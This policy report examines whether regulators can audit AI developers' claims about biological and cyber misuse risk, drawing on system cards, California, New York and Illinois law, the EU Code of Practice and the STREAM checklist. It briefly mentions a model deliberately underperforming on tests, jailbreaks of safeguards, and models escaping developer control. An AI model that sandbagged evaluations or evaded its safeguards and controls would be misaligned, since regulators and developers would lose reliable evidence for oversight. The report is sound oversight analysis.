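# Can regulators audit AI developers' safety claims about biological and cyber misuse?

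## Safety claims and what it means to audit them

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train general-purpose AI models that answer questions, write software and carry out research tasks. Knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher or a network defender can also help someone who wants to spread a disease or break into a hospital's computers. When a developer releases a powerful new model, it therefore usually publishes a judgement about how much the model could help such a person. Outsiders can rarely check this judgement because much of the evidence is confidential, often for good reason. The company that runs the tests also earns money from the release. In an audit, an independent examiner with access to the evidence checks the company's claims for the people who have to rely on them.

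Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. In this section, a model is benign if its release adds no serious ability to cause biological or cyber harm, either because the model lacks the capability or because safeguards keep people from using it. A benign model may still do damage that nobody asked for, such as deleting a customer's files. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, lists intentional misuse and unintended behaviour as separate categories of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise has a separate threat model for misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend. A misuse audit has to test what a determined person can get from a model, whereas an audit of the model's own conduct examines what it does unprompted. The two overlap in one respect,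 because a model that deliberately underperformed in tests would also make the evidence on misuse unreliable.

### How a developer arrives at a safety claim

The process starts with thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets its own in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers weapons that already exist. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons and is a much higher threshold. MCNAIR, whose reviewers examined Anthropic's finding on an earlier model, describes it as the point where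 a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed for a new weapon.

Both thresholds are about uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who has the textbook, even if the output looks alarming.

Next the developer runs evaluations. Brundage and colleagues use the word for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. The most important kind here is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests how well a model performs tasks that would help someone cause severe harm. Software can score some of these tests automatically, but others need specialists who work with the model for hours and judge its output. Developers also rely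 on red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail as an attacker would. Anthropic uses the term both for experts who probe how far a model could help with novel weapons and for automated attacks on a model's defences. The expert probing yields evidence about the model's abilities and the automated attacks about its protections, so readers learn little if they are told only that a company "red-teamed" a model.

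Developers choose safeguards based on the results. They can train a model to refuse, run classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), monitor accounts, or restrict who gets access. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its safety findings, Anthropic (2026) explains that it released the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 with narrower biology safeguards than Claude Opus 5.5 because it estimated that Sonnet was far less skilled at novel-weapons work. If that estimate were wrong, Sonnet would have the wrong safeguards.

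Finally, the developer publishes a system card, a technical report on how it developed and tested the model, what it found, and how it has deployed the model. System cards are very long, and most readers see only the summary.

### Capability claims, safeguard claims and process claims

The summary of a system card usually mixes three kinds of claim. A capability claim is that a model cannot give a certain level of help with a harmful task. A safeguard claim is that refusals, filters, monitoring or access limits prevent a model that could help from doing so. A process claim is that the developer followed its own published safety procedure.

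Anthropic's release of 1 September 2026 shows the difference between the first two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as a single model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 goes mainly to approved users, with safeguards that allow their work. An auditor's findings about the underlying model's knowledge of virology would apply to both products, while findings about the public filters would apply only to Fable.

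To check a capability claim, an auditor needs results from tests run with the model's product safeguards switched off, by people who tried hard to draw out its full ability. Anthropic runs its threshold tests this way. Without these conditions, a weak result may reflect a filter or too little effort by the testers, rather than a lack of ability in the model.

Auditing a safeguard claim requires attacking the product as customers receive it, with every layer running. Results for a single layer can make the product look safer or less safe than it is. Anthropic tested several models alone, without their outer filters, by giving them 61 prohibited cyber requests ten times each. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of them and Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%. These results show that Opus 5.5 relies somewhat more on its outer filters, but they don't show how often a prohibited request gets through the whole system.

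To check a claim about process, an auditor needs records such as dated test plans, drafts and minutes of the release decision, as well as interviews with the staff who signed it. Experiments on the model cannot show whether the company finished its tests before it decided to launch.

### One sentence from a system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic writes that "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities" but not CB-2 capabilities. It adds that the model has the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An auditor would have to break these statements down further than a hurried reader, who might summarize them as "the model can help with known weapons, cannot help with new ones, and has filters".

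| What the passage states or implies | Kind of claim | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applied the definitions of CB-1 and CB-2 in force at the time | Process | The policy text, its version history and the date of the decision |
| Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models that Anthropic placed at CB-1 | Capability | Results for both, from the same tests under the same conditions |
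| Mythos 5.1, the model used for comparison, was below CB-2 | Capability | The full record behind that earlier finding |
| Opus 5.5 shares the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 | Capability | Notes from the expert sessions, the experts' qualifications, their time and tools |
| Those weaknesses stop the model from replacing scarce experts | Capability | The reasoning from test results to real projects, and any dissent |
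| Opus 5.5 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Safeguard | The settings in operation on each product, by date |
| Those safeguards block the help that CB-1 describes | Safeguard | Attacks on the released product |

Anthropic writes "we treat" and does not state that Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1. On the Transparency Hub, it explains that the model is broadly as capable as predecessors it had "conservatively treated" as able to help, and for Mythos 5.1 it concedes that nobody can say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold. Anthropic is assuming the worse case, and an auditor has little reason to contest that, since an error would only mean stronger safeguards than the model needs. But once a company grants that its model may help an amateur make a known weapon, the model is safe only if the filters work.

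An error about CB-2 would have the opposite effect, leaving a dangerous ability unrecognised. Anthropic concludes from Opus 5.5's weaknesses that the model cannot substitute for scarce human experts. Expert red teamers found that it struggled to produce genuinely new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise did not catch. These observations could all be accurate and the conclusion still wrong, for example if a capable team learned to catch the errors and used the model for everything else. MCNAIR's reviewers, who had only public evidence, noted that the equivalent finding for Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on labour-intensive evaluations, which outsiders cannot easily rerun.

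Other releases rely on the same judgement. Anthropic reasons that Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 and so must also fall below the higher threshold. It makes a similar argument for the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, which it tested for biological risk using only automated tests. The inference is reasonable, but a mistake about the most capable model would carry over to the less capable ones, so an auditor with limited time would do best to spend it on the most capable model.

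Confirming that a model is below the CB-2 threshold also doesn't show that it is safe without safeguards. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model was below the threshold but could, without safeguards, give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5.1 made modest gains over Mythos 5 in automated tests of novel-weapons skills, and Opus 5.5 performs much like Mythos 5.1, so Opus 5.5 could probably give significant uplift to such attackers too if its safeguards were off.

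The phrase "the same safeguards as Fable 5" could describe one set of filters in June and another in September, and an auditor who tested the first would learn little about the second. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to stop them from catching innocent questions, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Fewer blocks need not mean weaker protection, if most of the blocks removed were false alarms.

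The card's cyber passages need the same treatment. Anthropic sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities, which is a capability claim based on what testers did not find. It also says that the cyber safeguards are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block). These are safeguard claims, and their strength depends on how long and how skilfully testers looked for weaknesses.

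### Auditing compliance and auditing truth

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between verification, assessment and audit. Verification means checking whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. An assessment is any exercise that involves evaluation, verification or both. An audit is a more demanding assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines evidence about an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that "stated information is accurate and/or that applicable standards are being met". For frontier AI, they add that the auditor must be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The assurance an audit gives depends on its depth, which they grade in levels.

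By that standard, most outside commentary on system cards falls short of an audit, though it may be useful. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's card with four of its predecessors and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The analysis examined how transparent and verifiable the documents were and did not set out to evaluate the models.

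The "and/or" in the definition allows two kinds of audit, and the choice between them matters a great deal for regulators. An audit of compliance compares what a company did with what its procedure, or the law, required. An audit of truth tests whether the company's claim about the model is correct. Suppose that a developer's policy calls for expert testing before every release. The developer hires qualified biologists, they find that the model would give an attacker no serious help, and a committee reviews their report and approves the launch. An auditor of compliance could confirm each step. But the biologists may have had two days and a version of the model without search tools, while an attacker would have months and every tool on the market. The company could therefore pass the audit even if its claim is false.

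Poor tests are only one way for this to happen, because a company also writes its own thresholds and can change them. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company documents, the CB-2 definition once referred to assistance for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 of the policy instead requires that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and it may be one. On their face, though, the two wordings differ, since a model could give a competent team real help without being able to replace world-leading specialists. A compliance auditor would apply whichever text was in force, while someone auditing for truth would have to ask what the model can do for that team, however the policy classifies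 it.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them. For example, a developer might follow its release procedure in June and later change its filters, so that by September its June claim about safeguards is no longer true, even though it did follow the procedure.

A developer can also break its own procedure while making a true safety claim. If it skips a required test on a small, weak model, its claim that the model is harmless may still be true. A regulator might want to punish the omission anyway, because the next model may not be weak, so compliance is worth auditing. But a law that requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it gives an auditor a standard only for the company's conduct. To judge the claim itself, an auditor needs the freedom to choose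 the tests and criteria, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, instead of validating the ones the company selected.

The outside testing of Opus 5.5 shows how easily a reader can mistake one kind of check for another. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names two external evaluators that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days and studied whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The study did not cover weapons, and METR warns in its published summary that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

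## What the laws require developers to disclose

Three American states and the European Union now require developers to disclose something about their tests, but the American statutes require much less than a long system card contains. Anthropic volunteered much of what it reported about Opus 5.5. An auditor has to know which disclosures the law required, because a company can stop making the voluntary ones at any time.

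The US federal government was the first to demand test results. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report red-team test results to the government for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The tests it described included whether a model made biological weapons easier for people outside governments to obtain, and whether it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. California later adopted the same threshold in state law, but it requires developers to report mainly to the public.

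### Who must disclose, to whom and when

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. She had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

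All three states use the same two categories of company. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The EU AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, regardless of the company's revenue.

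| Law | Who must report on safety tests | What they disclose about tests and outside testers | Recipient and timing | Permitted redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement | The public, at or before release; summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or to comply with other law |
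| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers whose models they develop, deploy or operate in the state | As in California | The public, at or before release; summaries on internal use to an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with framework duties from January 2028 | Large frontier developers | As in California, in machine-readable form | The public, at or before release; summaries on internal use to the state emergency management agency | As in California |
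| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025, with the Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk; the Code binds only its signatories | Under the Code, all relevant results, the methods behind them, sample outputs and available reports by outside evaluators | The EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release; the public gets a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce risk | None in the AI Office's copy; the public summary may leave out sensitive material |

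Under the American state laws, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to publish a much less detailed report. It must list the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A start-up with a very capable model and little revenue could therefore comply without reporting any safety tests.

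### What a Californian summary has to contain

According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, a large frontier developer must publish "summaries" of its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework, "the results of those assessments", "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. A company can meet this requirement by including the information in its system card.

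SB 53 prescribes no test and no pass mark, and it does not require developers to release any transcripts or raw scores. A developer could arguably satisfy all four clauses by stating that it assessed the model for catastrophic risk under its framework, that the model stayed below every threshold, that one outside group took part in the biology tests, and that a committee reviewed the results before launch. Such a statement would leave out which tests the company ran, how long the experts worked, whether it switched off the safeguards, and what score would have counted as dangerous. Anthropic's account of the errors that its expert red teamers found in Opus 5.5 goes far beyond this minimum.

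The clause on third parties is just as loose. A company must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can answer "none." A company that did hire evaluators need not name them, describe their access or report their conclusions.

Legislators had reasons not to prescribe tests. A test written into a statute would quickly become outdated, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But neither is a reason to let a developer keep quiet about the tests it chose for itself. The California legislature declared in the act's opening findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary because not all developers' reports were consistent and sufficient. The operative text makes reporting mandatory but sets no standard for how much a summary must contain, and only encourages companies to match or exceed the industry's best practice.

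SB 53 lets a developer publish its report "before, or concurrently with" a model's release, so it doesn't set aside time for an outside check before launch. It also doesn't assign any agency to read the reports, although the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish one.

A new report is also due when a developer deploys a substantially modified version of an existing model. The developer's own framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial. This matters for safeguard claims because a company can change its filters without changing the model. Anthropic did this when it loosened Fable 5's biology blocks, a change Constantin reported. The wording does not clearly require a company to publish a new summary after such a change.

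Under the statute, a company "deploys" a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, and sharing it with outside evaluators does not count. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months before it must publish a report. During that time, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company specifies. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

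### The framework behind the summary

The summaries refer to a second document, the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and how the company weighs test results when deciding whether to release a model. The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, and it chooses the thresholds itself.

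A developer must comply with the framework it publishes. This lets auditors check its conduct against its commitments, but it also rewards vagueness, because a more precise commitment carries more legal risk even though it gives the public better information. A developer that promises twenty days of testing by independent virologists, for example, breaks the law if it stops after ten. It would have much more latitude if it had promised only "appropriate expert review."

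The developer may also rewrite the framework. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the justification does not have to convince anyone outside the company. The rule would be useful for changes like Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold, which ConductAtlas tracked, because readers could compare the old and new wordings and see the company's reason for the change.

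### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All of these duties depend on one definition. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

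- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The biological part is about help given to a person, so it fits misuse fairly well, but it leaves "expert-level" undefined. Coaching an amateur the way a trained virologist would is probably expert-level. Patient, undergraduate-level help might not be, even if the amateur needed nothing more. The act also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, which resembles the idea of uplift. The other source cannot be a foundation model (the broad, general-purpose kind of model that the act covers), so a developer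 cannot use the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information. The exclusion also covers only information, and help with diagnosing why a particular experiment failed has no obvious equivalent in published sources.

The cyber part of the definition is much narrower. On a plain reading, it excludes an attack on a hospital network in which a criminal reads the model's reports and chooses each next step, however much damage results, because a human is supervising the model's conduct. It probably covers the attack if the criminal starts the model and leaves it to work alone for a week. Two legal summaries read it the same way. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes this part as criminal conduct or a cyberattack "without meaningful human intervention", and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also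 ties cyberattacks to the absence of meaningful oversight.

The narrow reading is stronger, though a regulator could argue for a wider one. The act refers to human oversight without limiting it to responsible humans, and where the drafters had particular people in mind, as in the clause about escaping control, they named the developer and the user. They also wrote a separate clause for assistance and left cyberattacks out of it. In support of the wider reading, a regulator could cite the legislature's findings, which mention "malicious uses" as well as malfunctions and list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers. The act also instructs courts to construe it liberally. A lawyer might add that a criminal's oversight is not "meaningful", because the word implies someone who would stop the harm.

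This gap is large because most cyber claims in a system card concern help to a human attacker. A developer could leave its tests of human-directed hacking out of its statutory summary unless its own framework treats such hacking as a catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the part on cyberattacks. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review some of the act's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and companies are at the frontier, not the definition of catastrophic risk.

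### Redaction and omission

A developer may redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Some redactions are clearly necessary, because a full record of a biology test could teach readers what the test was meant to detect, and a detailed account of a filter's failures would help people defeat it. The trade-secret ground is broader, since a company may consider its test methods valuable.

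The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the concern that prompted it allows, and keep the redacted information for five years. SB 53 itself gives no agency the right to request the unredacted text, although the attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit.

These safeguards apply only to material that a developer wrote into a document and then removed. If a company never mentions an inconvenient test in its summary, it has redacted nothing, so this clause does not require it to publish a justification or preserve the record. Its main legal constraint is then the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor working from the published report can count the redactions, but would need a list of every test the company ran to count the omissions.

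### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act required a safety and security protocol that detailed the company's testing procedures, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment replaced this with California's framework, definition of catastrophic risk and transparency report. The amended law requires a public report at each release, which the original did not, but it drops the explicit duty to describe how the company tests.

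The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in ways that could matter to an auditor. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which gives the state a basis for objecting to a vague framework. A company needs the agreement of the new office in the Department of Financial Services to send its internal-use summaries on a different schedule. That office may also make rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" for safety and transparency. New York could therefore ask for test methods or fuller results without a new statute, if the courts accepted its reading of the act.

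To operate in New York, developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office. Like a company registration, it lists the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and it contains nothing about evaluations. Illinois has a similar filing.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", a phrase that neither of the other states' laws contains. Researchers could use these files to track how often each company reports outside testing, or to notice when a test reported for one release is missing from the next. But the format adds no evidence, so if a company reports only that its model stayed below a threshold, a program still can't test that claim.

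Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois disclosure statement and whistleblower duties start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties in January 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no date of its own, so it appears to start with the rest of the act in 2027. Those reports summarise assessments made under the framework, which Illinois does not require until a year later, but large developers already have frameworks because California requires them. The Illinois act differs from the other two laws mainly in requiring an annual outside audit from 2028, and the auditor will see unredacted versions of the published documents.

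Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all of them. If so, California's definition in effect applies nationwide, with its narrow cyber provision and undefined summaries.

### The fuller report that goes to the EU's AI Office

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers must also keep detailed technical documentation of their evaluation strategies, criteria, metrics and results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

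The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show the Commission by other means that it does.

Signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. It contains all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks and explains how the company ran and scored each test. It also describes the company's elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, for instance through better prompts, tools or further training. The report compares the scores with human performance where that makes sense and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and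 outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can request more samples.

The random samples are more useful to a regulator than a summary. A company that picks its own examples can choose ones where the model fails to give dangerous help, while five random samples give the regulator a chance of seeing it succeed. But if a model gives dangerous help in one answer out of fifty, five random samples will include no such answer about nine times in ten.

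The Code also requires more detail about external evaluators than California does. Signatories must describe the access and resources they gave evaluators and supply any available reports, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. If they used no external evaluator, they must explain why, whereas a Californian developer could simply report that none took part.

Besides giving test results, the signatory must use the report to justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable, including its safety margin, and identify foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For a model like Opus 5.5, one condition might be that a skilled team learns to catch the model's scientific errors. A regulator could then ask whether anyone had tested for this.

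The Code is also broader on cyber misuse. Its list of systemic risks includes "cyber offence", which covers models that substantially lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the impact of their attacks. The developer must assess this risk even if a person directs every step of the attack.

The European Code also has weaknesses. Like the American state laws, it lets each company define its own risk tiers and decide how much risk to accept, so there is no common standard for acceptable risk. A signatory may do less testing if it can show that its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, which relies on the same inference Anthropic drew from Opus 5.5 to its smaller models. In some cases, a company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release if it sends an interim version on time. The detailed report stays with the AI Office. Signatories publish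 a summary only as far as it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. Independent researchers in Europe may therefore learn no more than readers in California, even though their regulator knows far more.

### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed rules that would go beyond the state laws. The most direct is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of the most powerful systems would have to submit them to a Department of Energy programme for testing before release. The government would then have its own test results and depend less on company summaries. LegiSletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records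 that the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on 29 September 2025.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose first title concerned frontier AI. In July, they and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced a separate bill on frontier AI, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

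The FRONTIER Act follows California's structure but changes the definition of catastrophic risk. Its provision on assistance covers help with a "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon" when that help is not publicly available. Adding cyber weapons would bring in many attacks that a person directs, which suggests that the drafters did not think the states' wording already covered them. The bill doesn't define a cyber weapon, so developers and regulators could still disagree about whether a tool for finding software flaws is one, for example. The bill also drops the requirement that assistance be "expert-level", which removes the question of whether simple but sufficient help from a model counts.

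Large developers would again have to publish a framework and comply with it, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for its contents. Those requirements could specify what the state laws leave open, such as how a company must define and assess a threshold. The bill counts a developer as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover a heavily funded company with low revenue, which the states' revenue test can miss. The Under Secretary could raise these figures and the computing threshold but not lower them, and so could not extend the law to smaller models if they gained dangerous abilities.

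The bill would also require annual compliance audits of large developers. If a developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same three years, licensed outside bodies would judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, adds that the government could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, subject to judicial review.

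None of this is law yet, as far as the latest trackers show. In early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, to which it was referred on 23 July. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated on 3 August, shows only one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

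If the FRONTIER Act passed, its effect on the states could be as important as its disclosure rules. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. New York's power to require fuller reports by regulation might then depend on whether a new rule under an existing statute counts as a new obligation.

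## What an evaluation report must contain to be checkable

In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card for its model o3 that included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. o3 scored 59%, the same as OpenAI's older o1, in a format where the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that designed the test, later ran both models in a harder format where they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. Nobody had misreported anything, since OpenAI disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommendation on format only after the card came out. But readers had no warning that the choice of format could hide a difference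 between the models.

### The STREAM checklist

The most detailed standard for such reports is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, each scored as one point, half a point or zero. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method, but not trials with human volunteers or open-ended probing by experts. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

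STREAM measures only how well an evaluation is reported, so a company could earn full marks by honestly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. The table summarizes their criteria.

| Item | What the report should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which version the testers used, and how it differs from the released one | The tested version may be weaker than the product |
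| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and how much effort went into overcoming them | A refusal may pass for ignorance |
| Tasks | The threat in question, the number of questions and a sample with its answer | A test of "biology" may only test recall of facts |
| Scoring | The answer format, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded, and how far graders agreed | Strict or careless grading may hide ability |
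| Attempts | The number of runs, the average and best scores, and the margin of error | A rare but dangerous answer may vanish into an average |
| Tools and budget | Prompts, software tools, and limits on time and computing | The model may have had less help than an attacker would give it |
| Human baseline | How many people took the test, their qualifications and their scores | Nobody can say whether 50% is poor or expert |
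| Threshold | Which score would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and when the company chose it | The company may have drawn the line after seeing the score |
| Interpretation | How long reviewers had, and whether they disagreed | A rushed or disputed judgement may look settled |

The resources testers give a model can be enough to reverse an evaluation's conclusion. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% when testers give it better supporting software, a larger budget and the best of five answers. In another of their examples, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. If that threshold were applied to the first example, the lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks the skill, but the higher score would call for further testing.

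A report must state how many questions each test contains, because scores on short tests are imprecise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with 33 questions. A model that answered 20 of them correctly would score 61%, but if the questions are a random sample of those the testers might have asked, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 77%. A company with a threshold of 70% could not be confident that such a model was below it.

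A capability claim requires testing with safeguards off. Developers often retrain a version of the model to refuse nothing, but this can damage its abilities. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological tests in which an earlier OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them, so they recommend testing both versions.

STREAM has items about the people who wrote the answer key and graded the answers, but no separate item for who ran the test. This is a gap because a company that runs its own test also chooses the format, the budget and usually the threshold.

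For cyber tests, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) also requires a report to describe the simulated network in detail, give the cost of each task, show that the tasks were not in the model's training data, and state how many attempts the model had. The number of attempts matters because a model that breaks into a test system in 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. The guide warns against presenting the best of many attempts as a single attempt, which makes a model look too capable. A developer making a safety claim may be tempted to do the opposite and report only the 10%. The 65% matters more when an attacker can tell which attempt worked. Someone attacking a server usually finds out quickly, but an amateur with ten laboratory protocols may have no idea which one is right.

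Even a report with all these details may not let an outsider repeat a test. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, comes with the raw model outputs, run logs and prompts. Developers are rarely free to publish that much about weapons-related tests.

### How published reports have scored

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three cards from spring 2025, for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, all three authors settled the differences, and the companies had a chance to object. Together, the three cards met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, but no single company came near that total. One of OpenAI's tests met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

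Seven criteria went unmet in all three cards. No company printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or specified what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how the results would combine to change its conclusion. Reed and colleagues would accept an indicative list of such results rather than a binding formula, as long as the company wrote the list beforehand and gave reasons for any later departure from it.

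Google's card shows how much a missing human baseline can matter. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had become worrying. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test than the model did.

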